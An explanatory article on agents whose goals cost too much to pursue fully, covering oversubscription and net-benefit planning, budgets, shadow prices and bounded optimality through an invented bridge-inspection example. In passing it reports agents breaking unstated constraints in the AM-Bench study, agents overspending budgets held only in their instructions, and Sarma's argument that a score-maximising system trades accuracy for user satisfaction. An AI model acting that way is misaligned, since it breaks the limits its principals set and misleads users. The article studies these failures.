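# Robot goals that cost too much to pursue in full

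## What it means for a robot's goal to cost too much

A robot's goal costs too much when reaching it completely would take more money, time, energy or computation than the result is worth, or more than anyone has to spend. "Robot" here covers physical machines and software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a person or a firm. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning*, a NASA paper by Smith (2004), reports that astronomers send space telescopes such as Hubble many more observation requests than the instruments can serve, and that planetary geologists pick out more rocks than a Mars rover has the time and energy to visit. A program that shops for groceries or looks for faults in code has a similar problem, since it can nearly always search longer for a slightly better result.

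### Agents, goals, costs and budgets

An agent is a system that works out its own course of action toward a goal. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) does not count a robot that follows a fixed trajectory as an agent, because someone has already decided its every movement. An engineer who writes out a robot's steps can calculate their cost in advance, but when an agent chooses its steps as it goes, the cost depends on choices it hasn't made yet.

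The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and usually the one who pays. A goal is a state of the world that the principal wants to bring about. Foster points out that people often express goals in ordinary language and leave them incomplete, so it can be unclear when a goal counts as satisfied and when the agent should give it up.

Cost is whatever the agent uses up in pursuing its goals, and it can't always be calculated for each goal separately. In an example of Smith's, a rover with eight units of energy could take a sample at one rock, photograph that rock, or photograph a second rock nearby. From the starting point, the sample alone takes seven units and each photograph alone takes five. The rover can take the sample and a photograph at the first rock, or photograph both rocks, for exactly eight units, because the two jobs share the long drive. Adding the separate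 costs would wrongly suggest that it has enough energy for only one job. Stating the cost of a single goal therefore always requires an assumption about what else the agent is doing.

A budget is a stated limit on how much of a resource an agent may use. The resource might be money, time, energy or, for an agent built on a language model, tokens, which are the fragments of text the model reads and writes. Foster contrasts budgets with the limits an operating system puts on ordinary programs. The operating system stops a program that exceeds its memory limit, whatever the program was for, whereas an agent has to plan around its budget.

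A budget can constrain spending in more than one way. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI shopping agents, expresses the shopper's budget as a cap, an approximate target ("around" some figure) or an explicit range. A cap sets only a maximum, but a basket can be too cheap for a target or a range, because these state how much the shopper wants to spend. The budget applies to the final payment, after coupons and delivery fees. From here on, "budget" means a cap on everything the agent spends.

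Full pursuit means carrying on with a goal until no further gain on it is possible, whatever the cost. Some goals reach that point early and at little cost. Others reach it only when the agent can exert no more effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of making as many paperclips as possible, where more effort is always preferable.

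### A bridge with 100 welds

In an invented example, a bridge owner tells a robot to inspect 100 welds, and each completed inspection is worth £200 to the owner. Ninety of the welds lie along a walkway and cost £10 each to inspect. The other ten lie under the deck, where the robot needs a hired platform, and cost £900 each. The owner's budget is £2,000. Unlike the costs of the rover's jobs, these costs do not depend on the order of work.

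Pursuing the goal in full costs 90 × £10 + 10 × £900 = £9,900, nearly five times the budget. But the 100 inspections are together worth £20,000, about twice their cost, so an owner who compared only the totals might well approve the job. All the waste is in the last ten welds, where the owner would pay £900 for each inspection worth £200.

### Four kinds of unaffordable goal

People who say that a goal "can't be done" may have any of four situations in mind.

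The goal may be impossible at any cost. Suppose one weld were inside a concrete pier, where no existing instrument could inspect it. A larger budget would not help, so the owner would have to drop that weld or ask for something else.

A goal may be possible but over budget, as inspecting the full set of 100 welds is. More money would solve this, which distinguishes it from an impossible goal. Each weld costs less than £2,000 to inspect, so only the combination is over budget. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a paper on explaining such conflicts to users, uses the term "minimal unsolvable subset" for a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Any three welds under the deck form such a group, because three cost £2,700 and two cost £1,800. A "minimal correction set" is a list of goals to give up that resolves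 the conflict and includes none unnecessarily. Giving up nine welds under the deck is one such list, and leaves 91 welds for £1,800. Giving up eight of them along with 70 on the walkway is another, and leaves 22 welds for £2,000. Both lists are minimal, but the owner is unlikely to value 91 inspections and 22 equally, so somebody still has to say what matters more.

A robot may not be able to tell whether a goal is impossible or would just take more time or money than is available. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking software for security faults, distinguishes outcomes that a fixed procedure can never reach from those it reaches so rarely that the budget or the deadline runs out first. Suppose a robot's scanner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a clear reading of an awkward weld on each independent attempt. There is about a 90% chance that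 the first hundred attempts will all fail, and the record would then look the same as that of a weld that no scanner can read.

The goal may also be affordable but worth less than it costs. Once the robot has finished the walkway for £900, it has £1,100 left. If it then spends £900 of that on a weld under the deck, the owner ends up £700 worse off. A budget doesn't prevent this, because the spending stays within it.

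In other cases, the agent may never be able to confirm that it has finished. Any inspection can miss a crack, so repeating it adds a little certainty, but on average less each time. Each further bit of certainty therefore takes more effort than the last.

### Three problems with three answers

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions, divide goals into hard and soft. A plan must achieve every hard goal to be valid. Achieving a soft goal adds value, but the agent may drop it. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) gives the example of a building-management system, where keeping energy consumption under a threshold could be a hard goal and keeping the offices clean could be a soft one.

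Whether goals are labelled hard or soft can determine whether a plan exists at all. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that achieves every hard goal at a total cost no greater than a bound $b$. If all 100 welds are hard goals and $b$ is £2,000, no plan exists. If they are all soft goals, the robot can inspect any selection of welds that costs no more than £2,000, and even inspecting none counts as a plan. Smith observed that most planning systems of the time expected a single goal made of many parts joined by "and", and failed unless they could achieve every part. A robot built on such a system would inspect no welds on this bridge, even though it could inspect 90 of them for £900.

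An owner who accepts fewer than all 100 welds must decide what to hold fixed and what to improve. *Deterministic Oversubscription Planning as Heuristic Search* (Domshlak and Mirkis, 2015) sorts planning problems by whether cost and value are each a constraint, meaning a limit the plan must not cross, or a preference, meaning a quantity to improve as much as possible. Three of the combinations each give the owner a different usable answer.

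| What the owner asks for | Cost | Value | Welds | Spending | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most welds within £2,000 | constraint | preference | 91 | £1,800 | £16,400 |
| 95 welds at the least cost | preference | constraint | 95 | £5,400 | £13,600 |
| The greatest net benefit | preference | preference | 90 | £900 | £17,100 |

Making both quantities constraints, all 100 welds for at most £2,000, gives the problem with no solution.

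Oversubscription planning means achieving as much as possible within a budget, which is the problem telescope operators face. The robot does the 90 cheap welds and has £1,100 left. It then does one weld under the deck, leaving £200, which is too little for another weld.

The reverse problem is to reach a set level at the lowest cost. If the owner's insurer accepts 95 inspected welds, the robot inspects the 90 cheap ones and five of the others, for a total of £5,400. Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026) describe both problems for public policy in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*. If $Y$ is the average outcome of a policy $p$ and $C$ is the share of people it treats, the first problem is to maximise $Y(p)$ subject to $C(p) \le B$, and the second is to minimise $C(p)$ subject to $Y(p) \ge T$. A government with a fixed fund for cash transfers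 to families faces the first problem, while one that has promised a certain level of school attendance faces the second, as do health ministries working to the World Health Organization's malaria targets.

Maximising net benefit requires no line of either sort. Net benefit is the value of what the agent achieves minus the cost of achieving it, in one unit. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, write it for a plan $\pi$ as

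$$u(\pi) = \sum_{p\,:\,\pi \models p} u(p) - c(\pi),$$

where the sum runs over the soft goals $p$ that the plan achieves, $u(p)$ is the value of each, and $c(\pi)$ is the total cost of the actions. For the bridge this comes to 90 × £200 − £900 = £17,100. A 91st weld would lower it by £700, so the robot stops at 90 and leaves £1,100 of the budget unspent.

The answers to the three problems also depend on different facts. If the budget rises to £3,000, the budget-limited robot inspects 92 welds, and the other two answers don't change. If the value of an inspection rises to £1,000, the robot that maximises net benefit inspects all 100, and again the other two answers don't change. An owner who doesn't know what an inspection is worth can't compute a net benefit, but can still use a budget or a target, at least when all the welds matter equally.

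Domshlak and Mirkis found that specialists, too, often use the name "oversubscription planning" for several different problems, although a method for one does not automatically work for another. For example, a planner can treat net benefit as a search for a single shortest path, but oversubscription planning does not appear to reduce to that.

### What "inspect every weld" leaves open

An owner who tells the robot to "inspect every weld" has described a final state without mentioning cost. The owner may mean all 100 welds whatever the bill, as many as the money allows, enough to satisfy the insurer, or every weld that is worth the trouble. All of these are reasonable, and the instruction fits each one. The ambiguity is awkward because it stays hidden for most of the job. All three robots in the table inspect the same 90 welds on the walkway and behave differently only at the 91st, so a trial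 on the walkway wouldn't show the owner which robot they had.

People often write goals like this. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a paper on how engineers decide what a system must do, Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000) say that first drafts of goals tend to be "too ideal". One of their examples requires an ambulance service to respond to every call about an incident by mobilising, within three minutes, an ambulance that can reach the scene within eleven. The service will fail on some calls because the nearest vehicle is too far away or the caller gives a confused location. The paper is more about such mishaps than about prices, but a service could avoid some of them by paying for spare ambulances, and the word "every" sets no limit on how many. The principal cannot always supply the missing figures on request. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*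 leaves the values of soft goals out of its definition on the assumption that users' preferences are hard to draw out and put into a formula.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents handle incomplete instructions. They divided a complete instruction into a goal (the final state, the deliverables and what counts as completion), the context needed to do the work, and constraints on how to do it. They then made one of these parts vague or removed it in 48 computer tasks, and recorded 20,160 runs across five language models and four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Unclear goals cut the rate of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points.

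Huang and colleagues did not answer requests for clarification, so some tasks went unfinished because the agents had sensibly stopped to ask. Their constraints concerned permissions, approvals and things to leave untouched, so the result applies to money only by analogy. If the analogy holds, an owner who forgets to mention the £2,000 should expect to have 100 welds inspected and be billed £9,900.

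People have proposed four ways to state and handle such a goal. One is to have the agent stop when the next part of the goal would cost more than it is worth. Another is to fix a budget and have the agent achieve the most valuable part of the goal that the budget allows. A third is to set a standard for what counts as enough and let the agent stop at an option that meets it, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The fourth is to have the agent report that it cannot meet the goal within its limits and ask the principal what to do. *LHAW* (2026) limits asking to cases where the information is worth the interruption.

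## The case for pricing the goal against its costs

Unless someone tells an agent what a goal is worth, the agent can't tell whether the next part is worth the resources it would take, so it can't know when to stop. Economists and decision theorists, who study how to choose well among uncertain outcomes, have long argued for giving agents this value. A bare goal only divides outcomes into success and failure, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer a success that uses fewer resources, and no guidance on what to give up when it can't have everything. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, called goals an insufficient basis for choosing actions. They preferred utilities, numbers expressing how good each outcome is, but conceded that utilities lack many of the computational advantages of goals.

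The planning version of this view is called "PSP Net Benefit", a name from *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning* (van den Briel, Nigenda and colleagues, 2004). The planner treats every goal as soft and looks for the plan with the greatest net benefit, which is the total value of the achieved goals minus the total cost of the actions.

The method is useful even when resources are plentiful. *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008) points out that achieving every goal may not be the best plan even when it is possible. Prices also let the agent respond to new information. On the bridge with 100 welds, if the hire firm cut its charges so that each weld under the deck cost £150 to inspect, the robot would add the ten welds there to its plan without waiting for new instructions.

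### Turning prices into ordinary planning

Pricing doesn't require a new kind of planner, which weakens the computational objection. Keyder and Geffner showed this by converting a problem with priced soft goals into one where every goal is hard and the planner looks for the lowest-cost plan.

The conversion replaces each soft goal with a new hard goal, which is to settle an item that stands for it. If the soft goal is true, the planner can "collect" the item at zero cost. If it is false, the planner must "forgo" the item and incur a penalty equal to the goal's value. Before settling any item, the planner must take a zero-cost "end" action, after which it can no longer take any of the original actions. Without that step, a planner could deliver a parcel, collect the item, and then carry the parcel off to another customer.

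Suppose a small footbridge has three welds, and inspecting each one is worth £200. The weld on the walkway costs £10 to inspect. The other two are under the deck, and to inspect them the robot must hire a platform for £300 and then spend £20 on each weld.

| Welds inspected | Cost of actions | Penalties | Converted cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £600 | £600 | £0 |
| Walkway only | £10 | £400 | £410 | £190 |
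| One under the deck | £320 | £400 | £720 | −£120 |
| Walkway and one under the deck | £330 | £200 | £530 | £70 |
| Both under the deck | £340 | £200 | £540 | £60 |
| All three | £350 | £0 | £350 | £250 |

In every row the last two columns add up to £600, the total value of the three goals. This follows from the definitions. If $\pi$ is the original plan and $\pi'$ the converted one, then

$$c(\pi') = c(\pi) + \sum_{p \text{ not achieved}} u(p) = \sum_{\text{all } p} u(p) - u(\pi),$$

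where $u(\pi)$ is the net benefit. The total value of all the goals is the same for every plan, so the plan with the lowest converted cost is also the plan with the highest net benefit.

The example also shows that "stop when the next step costs more than it brings" only roughly summarizes the view. After the walkway weld, one more weld would cost £320 and bring £200. A robot that judged one weld at a time would stop there with a net benefit of £190 and miss the plan with a net benefit of £250. The planner has to compare whole plans because the two welds under the deck share the hire charge. If the hire cost more than £360, stopping at the walkway would be right.

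Keyder and Geffner tested the conversion on problems from the 2008 International Planning Competition. An ordinary cost-minimising planner solved 78 of the 180 converted problems optimally, while the best specialist net-benefit planner had solved 71 of the originals. In a second test, with planners that look for good plans without proving them best, an ordinary planner found the best plan, or tied for it, on at least 97 of 110 problems, compared with 34 for the best specialist.

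Benton and colleagues had found, to the contrary, that their specialist planner beat a version of itself that worked on converted problems. Keyder and Geffner attribute this result to two faults in that version. Its estimates of remaining cost were so uninformative that it gave up every soft goal, and it wasted effort settling the same items in different orders. If they are right, the conversion works well only with a planner that estimates costs well.

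Pricing may still make planning harder. According to *Cost-Optimal and Net-Benefit Planning* (2015), finding a cheapest plan is no harder, on a fine-grained measure of difficulty, than finding a shortest one when every action has a positive whole-number cost. It is much harder if some actions are free. Net-benefit planning is also that hard, even when all the costs and values are positive whole numbers. This is consistent with the conversion, in which "collect" and "end" are free actions. *On the Computational Complexity of Partial Satisfaction Planning* (2025) adds that giving all goals the same value and all actions the same cost makes oversubscription planning easier, but not net-benefit planning.

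### Thinking also costs time

An agent may use more time and computing power searching for the best plan than the improvement is worth. Van den Briel and colleagues found that planners relying on rules of thumb produced plans of similar quality to those from a more exhaustive method, with a small fraction of the computation. Benton and colleagues built a planner that starts from the empty plan and keeps the best plan it has found so far, so a user can interrupt it at any moment but still has to decide when.

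Pricing deals with this by treating a computation like any other action. The value of one more computation is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus the value of the time it takes. A computation that could not change the decision is worth nothing. If the owner of the larger bridge values an inspection at £200 and knows a weld under the deck costs between £700 and £1,100 to inspect, the robot gains nothing by working out the exact figure.

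In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) prove a simple version of the rule. Suppose an agent can choose among several decision procedures, where procedure $i$ takes time $t_i$ and leads to a decision of quality $q_i$, and each unit of time costs $c$. The agent does best by running the one procedure with the highest $q_i - ct_i$. For example, a shopping agent might save its user £10 by searching for one minute, £14 by searching for five, or £15 by searching for an hour. If time costs 10p a minute, the net savings are £9.90, £13.50 and £9.00, so the agent should search for five minutes. At 1p a minute it should search for the hour, and at £2 a minute it should search for only one minute.

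Working out how long to think takes time too. Russell and Subramanian observe that this second problem is often harder than the original one, so an agent that tried to solve it perfectly before every decision might never act. Their answer is to have the designer choose among programs, before the agent starts work. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

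where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average value of what happens when program $l$ runs on that machine in the range of situations $\mathbf{E}$.

A chess program that searched every line to the end would always find the best move, but it would lose on time under tournament rules. Of the programs that can run on the same computer, the one with the best expected results under those rules is bounded-optimal, even though it will sometimes choose a bad move.

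An uncertain deadline can change which program is best. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The procedure that gives the best decision, with a quality of 0.7, takes seven seconds. Run alone, it averages only 0.21 because the deadline comes first 70% of the time. Running a two-second procedure of quality 0.2 and then a five-second one of quality 0.5 averages 0.25, since the agent usually has at least a poor answer ready.

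Bounded optimality tells a designer what to aim for more than how to achieve it. Russell and Subramanian construct boundedly optimal programs only for very simple agents, and expect strict bounded optimality to be difficult to achieve when the space of programs is larger. Bounded optimality also requires the designer to know $V$, and therefore how much time is worth.

### Infinite, missing and mistaken prices

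An owner who considers safety priceless might give every inspection an infinite value. But infinity minus £10 and infinity minus £10 million are both infinite, so the formula gives the same score to a cheap and an expensive way of inspecting the same weld. It also gives 100 inspections the same score as one. Weighting the values by probability doesn't solve this, because a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite value has the same infinite expected value as a certainty.

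Planning researchers avoid this by keeping compulsory goals separate from valuable ones. Keyder and Geffner allow only finite values for soft goals and leave any hard goals as they are. Russell and Holden (2010), in *Handling Goal Utility Dependencies in a Satisfiability Framework*, translate planning into a set of logical conditions, each with a penalty for breaking it. The penalty is a whole number for a soft condition and a special non-numeric symbol for a hard one. A robot with 100 hard goals will still look for the cheapest way to inspect all 100 welds, but it will pay £9 million for the platform if no cheaper way exists. With a very high finite value, such as £1 million a weld, the robot would at least give up once the cost was high enough.

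More often the owner has no figure to give. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2009), in *Planning with partial preference models*, note that the planner then has to offer the owner a set of plans. The usual choice is the Pareto set, which contains every plan that no other plan can improve on in one respect without being worse in another. If all 100 welds on the bridge matter equally, this set is the cheapest way of inspecting each number of welds from 0 to 100. It excludes wasteful plans, such as hiring the platform while welds that are cheaper to inspect remain, but still leaves the owner with 101 options. Nguyen and colleagues add that finding the whole set takes a great deal of computation for many problems.

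Some values may have no exchange rate. Suppose closing the bridge for a day would cut off a village, and the owner could avoid the closure by paying an extra £5,000. The owner can't say which is worse. If the two were exactly equal, reducing the bill by £100 would make paying the better option. If the owner still can't say which is worse after the reduction, no single price for the closure represents what the owner thinks. The formula can only treat one option as better than, worse than or equal to another, so it can't represent two options that are not equal when neither is better.

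Goals achieved together may also be worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. In Russell and Holden's rover example, a photograph and a rock sample from the same site should be worth more together than separately. A buyer who wants one set of chairs would be worse off with two, because the second set gets in the way. The principal can assign values to combinations of goals, but 100 goals have about $10^{30}$ combinations. Russell and Holden's method makes this manageable by splitting the goals into small groups and adding up the groups' values, which works only if the important connections are between goals in the same group.

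Other prices are wrong guesses. For the bridge with 100 welds, the answer changes at only two points as the owner varies the value of an inspection.

| Value entered for each inspection | Welds inspected | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Below £10 | 0 | £0 |
| Between £10 and £900 | 90 | £900 |
| Above £900 | 100 | £9,900 |

If an inspection is really worth £200, an owner who enters £800 loses nothing. An owner who types an extra zero, making it £2,000, pays £9,000 for ten inspections worth a total of £2,000. An owner who enters £2 gets no inspections and misses out on £17,100 of net benefit.

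Close to a switching point, a small mistake in the price changes the bill enormously but does little harm on this measure. Suppose an inspection is worth £890 and the owner enters £910. The robot spends an extra £9,000 on inspections worth £8,900, so the owner is only £100 worse off. A rough estimate is therefore often good enough, which is a real strength of pricing. But the owner must have the extra £9,000. Pricing doesn't cap the total bill, so an owner who could not survive an unexpected £9,900 also needs a spending limit.

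Mistakes about cost can do more damage because the robot can repeat them. Suppose it expects to finish a weld worth £200 for £150, and fails. It has already spent that money whatever it does next, so if it still expects to finish for another £150, trying again looks worthwhile. After six such attempts it has spent £900 on a £200 weld, although each attempt looked worthwhile when the robot made it. To prevent this, the robot must also revise its cost estimate after each failure.

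A penalty may also be attached to the wrong thing, though leaving a cost out entirely is a separate and larger problem. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, studied agents that have to change their plans partway through. One approach they considered penalizes every departure from the old plan, and another penalizes every broken commitment to another agent. In tests in a simulated warehouse, these measures were poor substitutes for each other, although one might expect an agent that sticks closely to its plan to break few commitments.

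### The price implied by every stopping point

Supporters of pricing argue that people who refuse to put a figure on a goal still imply one when they decide where to stop. A robot might inspect the 90 welds on the walkway, at £10 each, and leave the other ten, which would cost £900 each. If its owner chose that stopping point by weighing cost against value, an inspection is worth between £10 and £900 to them. Writing the price down only makes that judgement visible, so that someone can question it.

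The reply is well supported for thinking time. Russell and Subramanian built a program that does well however quickly delay reduces the value of its answer, provided it runs on a faster machine. The designer can therefore build the program without knowing that rate. But when the value falls at a steady rate, the program needs the rate, or a quality target calculated from it, to determine when to stop.

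They also found that if the agent faces a deadline and a signal announces it, the program can stop at the signal and needs no price. The owner of the bridge may be in a similar position. The robot that stops at 91 welds because it has reached the £2,000 limit has spent £900 on one inspection under the deck and did not spend £900 on the next. If the welds are equally valuable, those two choices fit only a value of exactly £900 per inspection. The robot that stops at 95 welds because of an insurer's rule implies the same value. But neither owner need have judged that an inspection is worth £900, and the £2,000 limit may simply be all a bank would lend. Economists do attach a price to a binding limit, called the shadow price, but it measures what the limit prevents, and the owner may never have chosen the limit.

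An observer can therefore usually read a price, or a range of prices, into a stopping point. This doesn't establish that the principal believes in that price, and it can't establish that the price is right. Nor does it help an owner who can't compare a village's lost day with £5,000, because having to choose between them doesn't give the owner an exchange rate.

The argument is most useful for comparing decisions. Suppose an owner has two bridges. On one, the robot spends £900 to inspect a single weld under the deck. On the other, it leaves 18 welds uninspected that would have cost £50 each. Spending the £900 on the second bridge instead would buy 18 inspections rather than one. The owner can see that the current spending is wasteful without knowing what an inspection is worth in pounds, as long as they know that the welds on the two bridges matter equally.

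## The case for fixed budgets and ranked rules

An owner who can't say what an inspection is worth can usually say how much they can spend. If a bank will lend at most £2,000, the owner knows the limit exactly, and nobody has to convert welds or a village's lost day into pounds before the robot starts work. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) distinguishes net-benefit planning, which treats cost and value as comparable, from oversubscription planning, which does not.

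People who disagree about values can still agree on a limit. Researchers from different fields may share one mission control centre, as *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* points out, and they all have to accept the plan. A geologist and an atmospheric scientist can both see how much battery the rover has left, even though they might never agree on how many cloud photographs a rock sample is worth.

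A limit is also easier to check. A bank statement shows whether the robot spent more than £2,000. To check whether it respected a price of £200 per inspection, an auditor would have to reconstruct what the robot expected each weld to cost when it decided. The owner can also enforce a limit from outside, for example with a payment card capped at £2,000. The cap works whatever the robot has concluded about welds, which is useful because an agent may overspend a budget that exists only in its instructions.

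With a budget, the owner still has to compare goals with one another. The owner no longer has to say how much a weld is worth in pounds, but does have to say how much each weld matters relative to the others, even if only that they all matter equally. If the planner doesn't have that information, *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) recommends returning every plan unless another plan achieves all the same goals and more. For the bridge with 100 welds, a budget of £2,000 would leave the planner with more than $10^{21}$ selections to return.

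### Putting a boundary up for sale

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that an agent will trade away any boundary that its designer expresses as a weight. If factual accuracy adds 100 points to an AI system's score, the system will give up accuracy to gain 101 points of user satisfaction. The same could happen on the bridge if the owner wants it to stay open and expresses this as a £5,000 penalty for closing it. If a hire firm then offers a platform for £5,100 less when the bridge is closed, the robot will close it. With a £50,000 penalty, the robot would still close the bridge if the discount were more than £50,000.

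Closing the bridge is correct, as a supporter of pricing can reply, if a closure really costs £5,000 and the owner meant that figure as a price. But many penalties are guesses used in place of a ban. The robot must also estimate the savings correctly. A robot that compares hundreds of offers will tend to pick one whose savings it has overestimated, and if the penalty is finite, that error can lead it to cross the boundary.

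Sarma goes much further and claims that no system that works entirely by maximising a score can be governed by norms, even with infinite penalties or ranked objectives. The argument about weights doesn't depend on this claim. Sarma also dismisses external filters because they manage the system from outside rather than letting it govern itself, but that doesn't matter to an owner who only wants the bill to stay under £2,000.

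Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a more technical case about training neural networks. Engineers often want a network to perform well while meeting some requirement, such as a limit on memory. The usual method is to add a penalty with a fixed weight to the quantity that training minimises. Sometimes no weight gives the right answer. In one of their examples, the task is to choose $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is about 0.87. Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimise

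$$\cos x + c \sin x.$$

For any weight $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. For any $c$ above 1, it is at 0, where $\sin x$ is 0 and $\cos x$ is at its maximum. At exactly 1, the two endpoints tie, so no weight produces $\pi/6$. The same thing happens with the bridge, where the robot's choice jumps from 90 welds to 100 as the price passes £900. An owner who wants the robot to stop at 91 has to use a limit.

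Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicated, the network had to work without at least half of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Finding a weight that came within one percentage point of this requirement took seven full training runs, whereas a method that works with the limit directly can get that close in one.

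Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 50% to 60% is a visible change that others can object to. They apply these arguments only to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties may suit softer preferences. They also warn that a network that met a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

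### Choosing which rocks to visit

Oversubscription planning grew out of scheduling telescopes and rovers. Before Smith wrote about it in 2004, most practical schedulers were greedy. They took requests in order of importance and accepted each one that still fitted. This works reasonably well for a satellite that hardly has to turn between observations, but badly for a rover, because each drive changes how much time and energy every later job takes.

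Smith's map of three rocks shows why. Rocks 1 and 2 are each four units of energy from the start and two units from each other. Rock 3 is six units from the start. Taking a sample uses three units and taking a photograph uses one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rover has 11 units, that a sample from rock 3 is worth 5 points, and that three other jobs are worth 3 points each: a sample and a photograph at rock 1, and a photograph at rock 2. A greedy scheduler picks the most valuable job first, so it sends the rover to sample rock 3. That uses nine units, and the remaining two aren't enough to reach another rock, so it scores 5. A rover that does both jobs at rock 1 and then photographs rock 2 uses $4+3+1+2+1 = 11$ units and scores 9.

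Smith first treated the problem as an "orienteering problem", in which a salesman tries to collect as much prize money as possible from a set of cities on a fixed amount of fuel. Solving this gives a suggested set of rocks and an order for visiting them. A full planner then works out the details that the simplified version leaves out, such as the saving from deploying the rover's arm once for two jobs. In preliminary tests on maps with 10 to 100 rocks, this approach typically improved the total value by 10% to 30% on average compared with greedy methods. The advantage shrank where valuable rocks lay close together, and disappeared once the rover had plenty of energy.

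Later definitions add hard goals. If $G$ is the set of soft goals, $u(g)$ the value of each, $c(\pi)$ the total cost of the actions in plan $\pi$, and $b$ the cost bound, the planner looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{g \in G \text{ achieved by } \pi} u(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(\pi) \le b,$$

and considers only plans that achieve every hard goal. In an example of Speck's, a rover must reach a site called Three Forks with its drone on board, which is the hard goal. On the way, the drone could photograph two places, one worth 10 and the other 15. Its battery holds 20 units. Photographing both would take 24, so the planner chooses only the place worth 15, which takes 18. With a smaller battery it might have to settle for the other place or for no photographs at all, but the rover would still have to reach Three Forks.

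A budget may also shrink after people have approved the plan. Spacecraft operators may then prefer to skip some commands, since a new sequence would need another safety check. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) studies this case, where the planner may delete actions but not add or reorder them. In its small example, the first action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1. The second costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2, but it can't happen without the first. With a bound of 10, the planner has to keep the first action and drop the second, even though the second costs less and achieves the more valuable goal.

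Deciding whether some shortened plan reaches a given value is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. A spacecraft's onboard computer may have little time to search for such a plan. Rabideau, Chien and McLaren, in *Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources*, therefore describe a fast method that can make near-optimal choices just in time.

### A limit on the average and a limit on every run

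The rover's planner knows what each action costs. When costs depend partly on chance, the owner also has to say whether the limit applies to the average bill or to each one. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$, receives a reward $r$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a running cost $c$. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

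$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B.$$

$\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all possible outcomes of the policy, so $B$ limits the average cost. If half of all runs cost £0 and half cost £200, the policy meets a limit of £100. That might be acceptable to a firm that runs thousands of such jobs, but an owner who has exactly £100 faces an even chance of a bill they can't pay.

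The agent may even create the variation in cost itself. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) notes that policies in the constrained version may do so. On the bridge, inspecting 91 welds costs £1,800 and inspecting 92 costs £2,700. If the £2,000 limit applies only to the average, the robot does best by inspecting 92 welds in two runs out of nine and 91 in the rest. It then spends exactly £2,000 on average, but two of the nine bills are £700 over the limit.

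A common way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price and adjust the price until the spending is right. Beutler and Ross, in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, do this with a Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$. If $R$ is the total reward and $C$ the total cost, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - B).$$

A program can search for the right $\lambda$ by raising it when average spending is over the limit and lowering it, but never below zero, when spending is under. Unlike a fixed penalty, this $\lambda$ is determined by the limit.

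At the solution, $\lambda$ is the shadow price, the extra reward from one more unit of budget. With £2,000 on the bridge, extra money goes to welds that cost £900 each to inspect, so one more pound brings 1/900 of an inspection on average. If an inspection is worth £200, that is about 22p. With a budget of £500, an extra pound would go to the walkway and bring a tenth of an inspection, worth £20. An owner with even a rough idea of what an inspection is worth can see that the first budget is too generous and the second far too tight. The owner can also use the shadow price to divide a budget between several uses. In the smooth case that *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* works through, the last unit spent on each use brings the same gain, since otherwise moving money between uses would increase the reward.

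The shadow price is less informative when the limit applies to every run. If a robot may never spend more than £2,000 and needs £2,700 to afford the 92nd weld, raising the limit by £1, or even by £600, gains nothing.

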